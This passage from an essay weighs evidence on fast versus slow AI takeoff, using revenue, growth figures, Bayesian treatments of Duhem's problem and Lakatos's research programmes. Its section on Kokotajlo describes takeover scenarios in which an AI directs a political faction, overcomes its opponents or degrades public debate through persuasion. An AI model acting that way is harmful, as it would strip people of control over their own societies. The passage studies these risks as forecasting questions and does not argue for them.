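Christiano had treated this lack of a prediction as a prediction that every tenfold step was equally likely. Byrnes considered that invalid and gave an analogy from physics. The law of conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be wrong to say that the law implicitly predicts a half-life somewhere between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, and then to trust the law less because the measured value was only one of many it allowed. Physicists predict the half-life from other things they know. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what the systems can do and how large their markets are. If his forecast failed, it would mean that he had misjudged the market, and it would not make fast takeoff less likely.

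Byrnes also argued that $1 billion had always been an easy target for AI. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. He thought nobody sensible would have predicted that AI could not earn $1 billion without a takeoff. In his view, slow takeoff implies an obvious prediction, that AI will pass $1 billion, and a controversial one, that it will become a $100 trillion industry. He thought only success on the second should count in its favor, but admitted that he was guessing at what people would have found obvious.

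### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied that any claim about takeoff speed implies limits on what earlier systems can do. If systems that Byrnes does not count as general AI transform the world economy before general AI arrives, takeoff is slow whatever happens afterwards, and the arrival of general AI is no longer the main event to prepare for. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that earlier systems will stay below roughly $10 trillion a year. Byrnes did not have to accept an even spread, but he had to believe that something would keep those systems below that level.

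Byrnes suggested that they might level off at the importance of the internet or the car, which would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change how people should prepare for general AI. Christiano didn't object to this view, but asked how likely Byrnes thought each possible plateau was. If Byrnes put all the probability on plateaus between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, then reaching $200 billion would be no evidence, but he would need a reason why AI could earn $1 trillion and not $10 trillion.

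Christiano also denied that early success had been obvious. He had not known in advance whether networks trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write code well enough to help programmers. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by these abilities, including himself, should change their mind. But he thought the revenue figure added nothing once they had done so, because $1 billion was tiny compared with an information technology industry of over $1 trillion.

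### Which parts of the arguments hold

Byrnes is right that the even spread is Christiano's own assumption. The fast takeoff hypothesis does not imply it, and the ratio of 3.5 is only as reliable as that assumption. He is also right that a prediction everyone shares is not evidence for any one view.

The tritium analogy fails at the top of the range because fast takeoff limits how much AI can earn beforehand, while conservation of energy doesn't limit how long a half-life can be. The probabilities someone assigns to the possible revenue plateaus below that limit must add up to one. Unless they all fall on plateaus above today's revenue, passing today's level is some evidence for slow takeoff. If *q* is the probability that AI would earn this much before a fast takeoff, the likelihood ratio in favor of slow takeoff is 1/*q*. Someone who thought AI had a 30 percent chance of levelling off below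 $200 billion before a fast takeoff would have a *q* of 0.7 and a ratio of about 1.4.

Byrnes's point about the size of the industry has become weaker. With $200 billion in revenue, AI is no longer tiny beside a trillion-dollar industry, and much of its recent growth came from writing software, which is far from simple translation. He expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people. Current revenue doesn't rule this out, since assistants to the world's office workers could earn far more.

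A reasonable value for *q* is between 0.55 and 0.85, so revenue on its own favours slow takeoff by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.8. This evidence partly overlaps with the capability trends, because customers pay for the same improvements that benchmarks measure.

### Why the date of takeoff matters

Christiano's calculation uses only the level of revenue and ignores how much time is left. He recognised one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without predicting anything about present systems, which is to believe general AI is so close that earlier systems will not have time to earn much. In late 2026 this belief is common among people who work on AI.

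Revenue must grow 50-fold to get from $200 billion to $10 trillion. That takes about 3.6 years if revenue triples every year. If the explosive phase is two years away, revenue has to grow sevenfold a year. The leading companies were growing that fast until August 2026, but their growth was slower in the autumn.

The same $200 billion can therefore be evidence for either hypothesis, as ordinary economic growth can, depending on when takeoff starts. It is plenty for a slow takeoff that peaks in five years or more, but far too little for one that peaks in a year. So Christiano was too quick to accept that revenue could never be evidence for fast takeoff. If AI automates AI research while revenue is still a small fraction of $10 trillion, one of the clearest predictions of slow takeoff will have failed.

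### Output and productivity

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is fast for a rich country but far below the 19 percent a year needed to double output in four years. Investment in AI infrastructure accounts for part of the growth, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not the AI it runs proves useful. Productivity is therefore a better test of what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the previous two years.

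Cunningham and colleagues summarise a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three. If they are right, neither kind of takeoff will reach the wider economy before 2029. But executives are not experts on where AI is heading, and they were answering about their own companies, most of which are not the ones where AI has changed the most.

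Official statistics also miss some of what AI is worth to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth substantially more to users than AI companies earn from them.

Fast takeoff and a slow takeoff that is still some years from its peak both predict small effects like these. Slow takeoff predicts them because AI revenue is only around one-thousandth the size of the world economy, by You and Bye's estimate. The table compares AI revenue with the world economy at its present size, assuming that revenue triples every year from that level and that AI adds as much to output as it earns.

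| Years from now | AI revenue as a share of today's world economy | Amount added to growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 8% | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 24% | 16 points |

For the first two years, AI's contribution would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. By the fifth year, the world economy would be growing about 19 percent a year. You and Bye stress that extending the trend this way is naive, and revenue is not the same as a contribution to output. But the example shows that ordinary growth in 2026 is not evidence against a slow takeoff that peaks in the early 2030s.

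### Adoption lags

New technologies have often taken years to raise productivity. In a textbook on economic growth, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt review research on steam engines, electric dynamos, lasers and computers. These technologies raised output in the long run, but companies first had to make expensive changes to the way they worked. Output and productivity could even fall at first. Suppose a company of 100 people assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI for a year. Its output per person falls by about 10 percent that year, even if the change later makes everyone 30 percent more productive.

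Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore attribute the weak productivity figures to companies still preparing to use AI. The executives' answers fit this explanation, since the executives expect more from AI in the next three years than they saw in the last three. But their answers also fit the simpler explanation that AI is not yet very useful to most companies.

AI may spread faster than steam or electricity did. Christiano has argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so that companies can deploy each generation widely before a much better one arrives. The growth of AI revenue supports his argument. OpenAI reportedly had $28 million in revenue in 2022, and the whole industry was taking in nearly $200 billion a year in 2026. The executive survey shows that companies buy AI faster than they get results from it.

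A long lag is also a problem for the slow-takeoff view. Suppose that companies need five years to reorganise around AI, but AI goes from human-level research ability to far beyond it in one year. The largest economic effects would then arrive after takeoff, and world output might double in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. Delayed adoption reconciles the weak figures with slow takeoff only if AI research also takes years to accelerate.

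### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of takeoff. He thought the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The AI abilities that cause it may differ from those that speed up growth, and may take effect after a different delay. He therefore saw no reason to expect the two to happen at the same time, and thought the point of no return would probably come first.

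He gave several examples. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but a single copy might be enough to direct a political faction. Gaining political or military power might take less time than building factories and competing with established companies. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it never appears in any market. AI that is very good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer deal with the danger.

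Kokotajlo also described how GDP could make a takeoff look faster or slower than it is. In one scenario, AI improves over several years in full view of a worried public, but companies are slow to adopt it. World growth then jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without passing through 30 percent. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though people had years of warning. In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes its opponents, and the point of no return comes almost at once. But the AI is so expensive that the economy takes years to change, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's definition.

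Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly accelerate until about 1850. Christiano disputed that growth accelerated so late. Britain's population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700. Both rates were high by the standards of earlier history. At 0.14 percent a year, a population grows more than 4,000-fold in six thousand years, but the usual estimates for the six thousand years before 1000 AD are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo answered that world output had also grown quickly in some earlier centuries, so an observer could have dismissed the growth before 1700 as noise. He agreed that the change was clear by 1700, but thought the point of no return had already passed by then. He also accepted that the most advanced countries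 are a better guide than the world as a whole, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

Kokotajlo's argument is convincing about what people should prepare for, and it shows why flat GDP is not reassuring. Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay ordinary until the end is one version of the same idea, and nothing in the 2026 statistics counts against it. Kokotajlo's argument matters less for choosing between the hypotheses as Christiano defined them, because slow takeoff is partly a claim about output.

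Output and productivity together probably have a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.1 for fast over slow takeoff. Fast takeoff predicts weak effects, but these are nearly as likely if a slow takeoff is still a few years from its peak. Combined with the factor for revenue, this gives a ratio of about 0.6 to 0.9, which modestly favours slow takeoff. The range is a judgement, and it assumes that the date of takeoff is very uncertain. Someone confident that AI will automate its own research by 2028 should put the ratio above one. None of this evidence clearly distinguishes slow takeoff from persistent bottlenecks, since AI could earn a great deal under either while AI research continued at the old pace.

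## How each side can absorb unwelcome evidence

Neither takeoff hypothesis predicts much by itself. Someone who expects a fast takeoff might predict that AI companies will soon report faster research, but only by also assuming, for example, that better coding tools speed up research as a whole. If the companies report no speed-up, they can drop that assumption and still expect a fast takeoff. Whether that is sound reasoning or an excuse depends on how doubtful the assumption already was and how well the rival hypotheses explain the report.

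### The Duhem–Quine problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions together. When a prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of the particle theory of light, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault's experiment found the opposite. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had considered it worth the trouble.

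The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the problem to all knowledge. A person who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none might be wrong about the houses, on another street, or mistaken about what brick looks like.

Astronomers twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an undiscovered planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist.

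### How Bayes' theorem divides the blame

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, showed that Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each assumption behind it. His main example is a slow acceleration of the moon that Newton's theory could not fully explain. The failed prediction also depended on an auxiliary assumption that tides, winds and similar influences did not change the earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling guessed that an astronomer of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. After the failure, the probability of the theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.003.

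Newton's theory survives because most of its rivals also failed to predict the acceleration. By Dorling's estimate, only about 2 percent of the probability that astronomers gave to rival theories belonged to ones that would have produced such an acceleration by themselves. That low figure matters more than whether the theory or the auxiliary assumption was more probable to begin with. Even if the theory starts at a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.07. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Nearly every rival theory predicted that living standards would rise, so when they did, the evidence had to count against Marx's theory.

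The same method applies to a company that reports no speed-up in its research, as Google DeepMind did in October 2026. The numbers below are illustrative. Fast takeoff has a prior probability of 0.5, and slow takeoff is the only alternative. The auxiliary assumption, that coding gains speed up research, has a prior probability of 0.6 and is independent of takeoff speed.

| Takeoff | Do coding gains speed up research? | Probability beforehand | Probability of the report | Product | Probability afterwards |
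|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5.8% |
| Fast | No | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 30.8% |
| Slow | Yes | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 28.8% |
| Slow | No | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 34.6% |

The products add up to 0.52, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Fast takeoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.37, and the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. Fast takeoff loses much more probability than Newton's theory did because the report is more likely under its rival, slow takeoff. If the report had the same probabilities under slow takeoff as under fast (0.1 with the auxiliary and 0.8 without it), fast takeoff would stay at 0.5 and the auxiliary would fall to 0.16.

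Someone who started at 0.9 for fast takeoff would fall only to 0.84, while their confidence in the auxiliary assumption would drop from 0.6 to 0.21. This follows from Bayes' theorem for anyone who starts with those probabilities, though it would look like stubbornness to an opponent.

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation for predictions that fail outright, which uses only the fact that the hypothesis and the auxiliary cannot both be true. Here that means deleting the first row of the table and rescaling the rest, which gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.29 and the auxiliary 0.43. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that this simplification assumes much more than it seems to. In the takeoff example, it ignores that the report was more likely in some of the remaining rows than in others, so the resulting probability is too low for fast takeoff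 and too high for the auxiliary.

Mayo objects on more basic grounds that the Bayesian method does not solve Duhem's problem. Given suitable probabilities, the method can reconstruct almost any verdict, so deciding what to blame becomes a matter of justifying the probabilities. The takeoff example is vulnerable to this objection. If a believer in fast takeoff decides after the report that companies would probably have hidden a speed-up, and raises the first row's probability of the report from 0.1 to 0.6, fast takeoff ends at 0.51 and the report no longer counts against it.

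### Defences of fast takeoff

**The threshold has not been reached.** Proponents of fast takeoff can argue that AI starts to improve itself rapidly only above some level of ability, so steady progress below that level is no evidence against their view. In an online discussion of Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, one commenter illustrated what the threshold might be by imagining copies of himself studying the internet for a thousand subjective years. He thought copies of him at twelve would probably achieve little, because they could not tell good ideas from bad ones or organise their work, while copies of him at nineteen might produce something extremely useful. He saw no reason to assume that results would improve gradually between those ages.

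El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the threshold defence. He argues that AI performance has followed smooth scaling laws over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sudden change. But he calculated the loss curve in his graph from the growth of training compute by assuming a scaling law, rather than using measured losses, so it would have been smooth whatever AI models had done. A year later, OpenAI's measured losses showed a sharp break, although its cause was probably ordinary.

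El Louadi also observes that yearly gains on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. By 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score, so their gains had to shrink. Neither graph is good evidence against a threshold.

A better objection is that people can keep raising a threshold that was never specified. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at 15 percent. If companies stayed well above it for a year or two and progress did not accelerate, this version of the defence would have failed.

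**Current systems are the wrong kind.** Byrnes used this defence against Christiano's argument from revenue, but it predates today's language models. In 2018 Nate Soares, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, said the central disagreement was about where most of the improvement in early general AI would come from. He expected it to come from new systems that improve much more steeply than existing ones. He thought such a system might pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon, soon after its developers finished it. He compared it with AlphaZero, which was a redesigned system and not just the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol given a little more training.

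This defence predates ChatGPT, so nobody invented it to explain ChatGPT away. But it makes nearly all evidence from language models irrelevant, including evidence that would favour fast takeoff. Someone who relies on it cannot also cite the acceleration at Anthropic or the break in OpenAI's loss as support for fast takeoff.

People who expect a fast takeoff can argue that AI companies have reasons to keep their best models and methods secret, so research inside the companies may be accelerating even if public data looks steady. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's internal index, which includes unreleased models, appears to have accelerated more than the public scores for the whole industry. But Google DeepMind could see its own unreleased models and still found no significant speed-up. Anyone who still makes this argument has to say which company is hiding the gains, or claim that the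 companies mislead outsiders even in their safety reports.

### Defences of slow takeoff

**The acceleration happened only once.** Reasoning training can explain the faster progress since 2024, and a backlog of research can explain the break in OpenAI's loss. Each explanation is plausible, but this defence gets weaker every time someone uses it. Suppose unrelated one-off accelerations happen at random, on average once every two years. The chance of at least one in a given year is 39 percent, so a single acceleration needs no special explanation. The chance of three or more is 1.4 percent, so a third "one-off" within a year would make a common cause much more likely.

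**The acceleration is confined to checkable tasks.** A proponent of slow takeoff can argue that AI's rapid progress in mathematics and programming will not spread quickly to the rest of research or to the economy. This defence works only if AI research depends heavily on judgement that a computer cannot check.

**Adoption lags explain weak growth.** History supports this defence, but a lag that outlasts takeoff would contradict slow takeoff as Christiano defined it.

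A defence deserves more credit if its supporters can name a result that would make them give it up. The table lists a possible result for each defence.

| Defence | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not reached | Set a numerical threshold and track the strength of the research loop | The loop stays well above the threshold but progress does not accelerate |
| Wrong kind of system | See whether language models can take over AI research | Language models fully automate AI research and go on to pass human ability without a new kind of AI |
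| Gains hidden inside companies | Let outside auditors see internal records on a fixed schedule | Internal progress matches public progress, a few months ahead |
| One-off acceleration | Forecast when the extra progress will end | The pace continues after that date, or increases again |
| Only checkable tasks | Have people grade open-ended work without knowing which model did it | Open-ended work starts improving as fast as coding |
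| Adoption lag | Compare companies that reorganised around AI early with similar ones that did not | The early companies are no more productive after several years |

One commenter said that if language models have not fully automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032, he would take that as strong evidence that progress needs a new kind of AI. He chose those years because he expects growth in computing power to slow and fresh training text to run short by then.

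### Has anyone seen evidence about takeoff yet?

In 2008 Yudkowsky used a chart that placed a "village idiot" and Einstein very close together on a scale of intelligence, with a chimpanzee far below them. Many readers took it to mean that AI would cross the human range almost at once. Someone wrote that recent years had proved the chart completely wrong, and in 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. People on LessWrong disagreed about what he had conceded.

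He added in his own defence that he had won one of the few clear bets anyone offered him on the subject, and that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He also thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quoted the admission on the forum. He had long considered the chart the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly addressed the error. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, asked what the evidence was, because he had understood the chart to be about how much room there is above human intelligence, which language models had not tested. Shlegeris agreed that he had misread it and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told him his first reading was right,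 because the admission was about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other.

Scholl also concluded that there had so far been little chance to observe whether takeoff would be slow, because neither of the doublings in Christiano's definition had begun and AI had no visible effect on world output.

Someone replied that takeoff had already begun in a form that earlier writers had not foreseen, with AI better than most people at some things, worse at others, and already speeding up programming and mathematics. Scholl answered that if takeoff had begun, or would begin very soon, it was roughly what Christiano would call fast. Christiano had expected growth of perhaps 50 percent a year before extremely powerful AI arrived, and nothing like that had happened.

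Scholl's argument limits how believers in slow takeoff can combine their defences. If they say that takeoff has not started, they can explain the ordinary growth figures, but they cannot count the smooth progress so far as an observation of slow takeoff itself. If they say that it has started, the ordinary growth figures become a serious problem for their view.

Events before takeoff can still be evidence about it, so Scholl goes too far if he means that none can. Christiano also made predictions about the years before the first four-year doubling, including large revenue and investment. One participant who reread the 2021 debate thought Christiano came out slightly ahead for predicting these and smooth progress in coding, but judged that Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet. He found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

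### Who changed their minds

Yudkowsky's admission counts against the kind of takeoff he described in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he said that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. If AI takes several years to go from a weak human thinker to a brilliant one, it becomes less likely that the next stage will take hours. But he did not say that he had become less confident of a fast takeoff, and his defenders argued that he had no need to, because language models are the wrong kind of system.

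Byrnes wrote in a 2025 essay that he still believed his scenario, in which a small team suddenly produces superintelligence. He acknowledged that most AI safety researchers considered it extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. Greenblatt replied that the scenario was not refuted, but that companies' enormous investment in earlier AI was evidence against it, because slower scenarios had predicted heavy investment while Byrnes's had predicted almost nothing about it. Greenblatt put the likelihood ratio at about 2 to 1 in favour of slower takeoff.

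That is a reasonable size for the update if the slower scenarios predicted the investment in advance. It is also small enough that Byrnes could accept it and barely change his view. Someone who gives the scenario a 90 percent probability would lower it to 82 percent.

*AI 2027* changed its dates, and Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) made fun of the scenario by changing the year in its title from 2027 to 2028 and then to 2030. The revision moved the start of takeoff but left its predicted speed unchanged. But each delay gives the economy more time to change before takeoff starts, and if it does change a great deal, the scenario will look more like a slow takeoff.

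The public record contains one clear concession, one modest update, several revised dates and at least one refusal to change position. None of these people switched sides. That is unsurprising when most of the evidence has a likelihood ratio between 0.5 and 2, but dogmatism could also explain it.

### Adjustments that make new predictions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a theory by how its defenders revise it over time. He called a series of theories with the same central claims a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that each programme has a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Lakatos accepted such changes, and considered a programme progressive if they led to new predictions and some of those came true. He considered it degenerating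 if the changes only explained failures afterwards, or if their new predictions kept failing.

A prediction counts only if it is surprising, meaning that neither the programme's rivals nor common knowledge already imply it. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, more precisely than any rival theory could. The comet returned at the end of 1758, about 76 years after its previous appearance. Marxists explained why the first socialist revolution happened in backward Russia and why workers' living standards rose, but Lakatos complained that they did so only after the event.

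In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the fast-takeoff view is that AI's ability will at some point rise extremely steeply, and the hard core of the slow-takeoff view is that weaker AI will transform the world first. Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast came true, but it was not surprising in Lakatos's sense, because many people who expected a slow takeoff would have made it too. Christiano's expectation of large AI revenue was more surprising in this sense, because Yudkowsky did not share it. But both predictions came from the original views, so they do not show whether later adjustments to those views were progressive.

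One adjustment in the LessWrong discussion did face a test. A defender of Yudkowsky's chart argued that language models reached roughly human level quickly because they imitate human writing, which is plentiful, and that progress then slowed to a relative crawl because there is much less writing by brilliant people to imitate. Greenblatt pointed out that METR's time horizons had grown no more slowly, and if anything faster, after the period when companies were rapidly scaling up pretraining.

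The defender replied that time horizons were the wrong measure. On this view, training takes a model from nothing to roughly human level by a simple method, but every advance past that point needs new human research. A fast takeoff would need a kind of AI that goes all the way to superintelligence in one continuous process. This may be true, but by Lakatos's standard the reply was a step backwards, because it replaced a claim that someone could check in 2025 with one that nobody can check until the new kind of AI exists.

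Another participant made a more useful adjustment, suggesting that language models are crossing the human range slowly because they make up for mediocre intelligence with enormous knowledge. He proposed measuring intelligence by how much data a learner needs. For example, a person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than an AI does. A critic answered that developers had hardly tried to make game-playing AI learn from few games, because it can easily generate more by playing against itself. The networks are also much smaller than the human brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data. Researchers could investigate this disagreement now by training larger networks on a limited number of games.

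Among the defences of slow takeoff, the backlog explanation of OpenAI's loss has the best claim to be progressive, because it implies something testable about other companies. If it is right, a company whose pretraining never stalled should have no comparable break. Anthropic's curve, published twelve days after OpenAI's, had at most a mild break. This result would be stronger support for the explanation if someone had publicly made the prediction before seeing the curve.

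Lakatos's standard sets no limit on how long to wait for a prediction to be confirmed. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. The shift was so small that astronomers could not measure it until 1838, nearly three centuries later. By then they had long accepted that the earth goes round the sun. A fast takeoff could likewise be coming even though nobody can yet detect any sign of it. But astronomers had other reasons to believe Copernicus's successors, and proponents of fast takeoff will need other successful predictions if no sign of it appears.

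### When a revision is reasonable

Changing an auxiliary assumption after a failed prediction is often the right response. Gershman (2019) notes that an assumption added to save a theory can lead to a discovery, as it did with Neptune. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, point out that scientists usually know more than the fact that a prediction failed. Other information can justify suspecting one assumption more than the rest. For instance, William Herschel had discovered Uranus only in 1781, so astronomers already had reason to doubt that they knew all the planets.

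Several auxiliary assumptions in the takeoff debate were doubtful before either side needed to reject them to explain unwelcome evidence. METR's 2025 trial had cast doubt on the coding gains, and coding is only part of research. A believer in fast takeoff can therefore reasonably explain Google DeepMind's result by questioning the link between coding and research. Economists had also documented long delays in the use of steam and electricity well before AI companies had any revenue.

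The claim that a company is hiding a large acceleration has weaker support. Companies do keep secrets, so outsiders can't be sure what they have, but secrecy is not a reason to think they have something dramatic.

### Stating the assumptions first

The simplest remedy is to write down the auxiliary assumptions and their probabilities before the result arrives. For the company report, each side would give its starting probabilities and the probability of the report in each of the four cases. Nobody could raise 0.1 to 0.6 afterwards without others noticing. Any differences between the two sides' numbers would also show what they disagreed about. Christiano did something close to this in 2022 when he said how far a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff.

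It also helps to count the defences each hypothesis needs. If fast takeoff fits the evidence only when three independent defences all hold, and each has a 40 percent chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 6 percent. If slow takeoff needs only two such defences, the chance that both hold is 16 percent. People who discuss the defences one at a time will miss this difference, because each may sound reasonable alone.

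The other remedy is to test the auxiliary separately, which is how Mayo thinks scientists usually solve Duhem's problem. A company could give some research teams better coding tools and measure whether they make more progress than the others. In the example, the probability of fast takeoff was 37 percent after the report. If the trial showed that coding gains do speed up research, only the first and third rows of the table would remain, and the probability would fall to 17 percent. If it showed that they do not, the probability would recover to 47 percent, because the original report would have been almost equally likely under either hypothesis.
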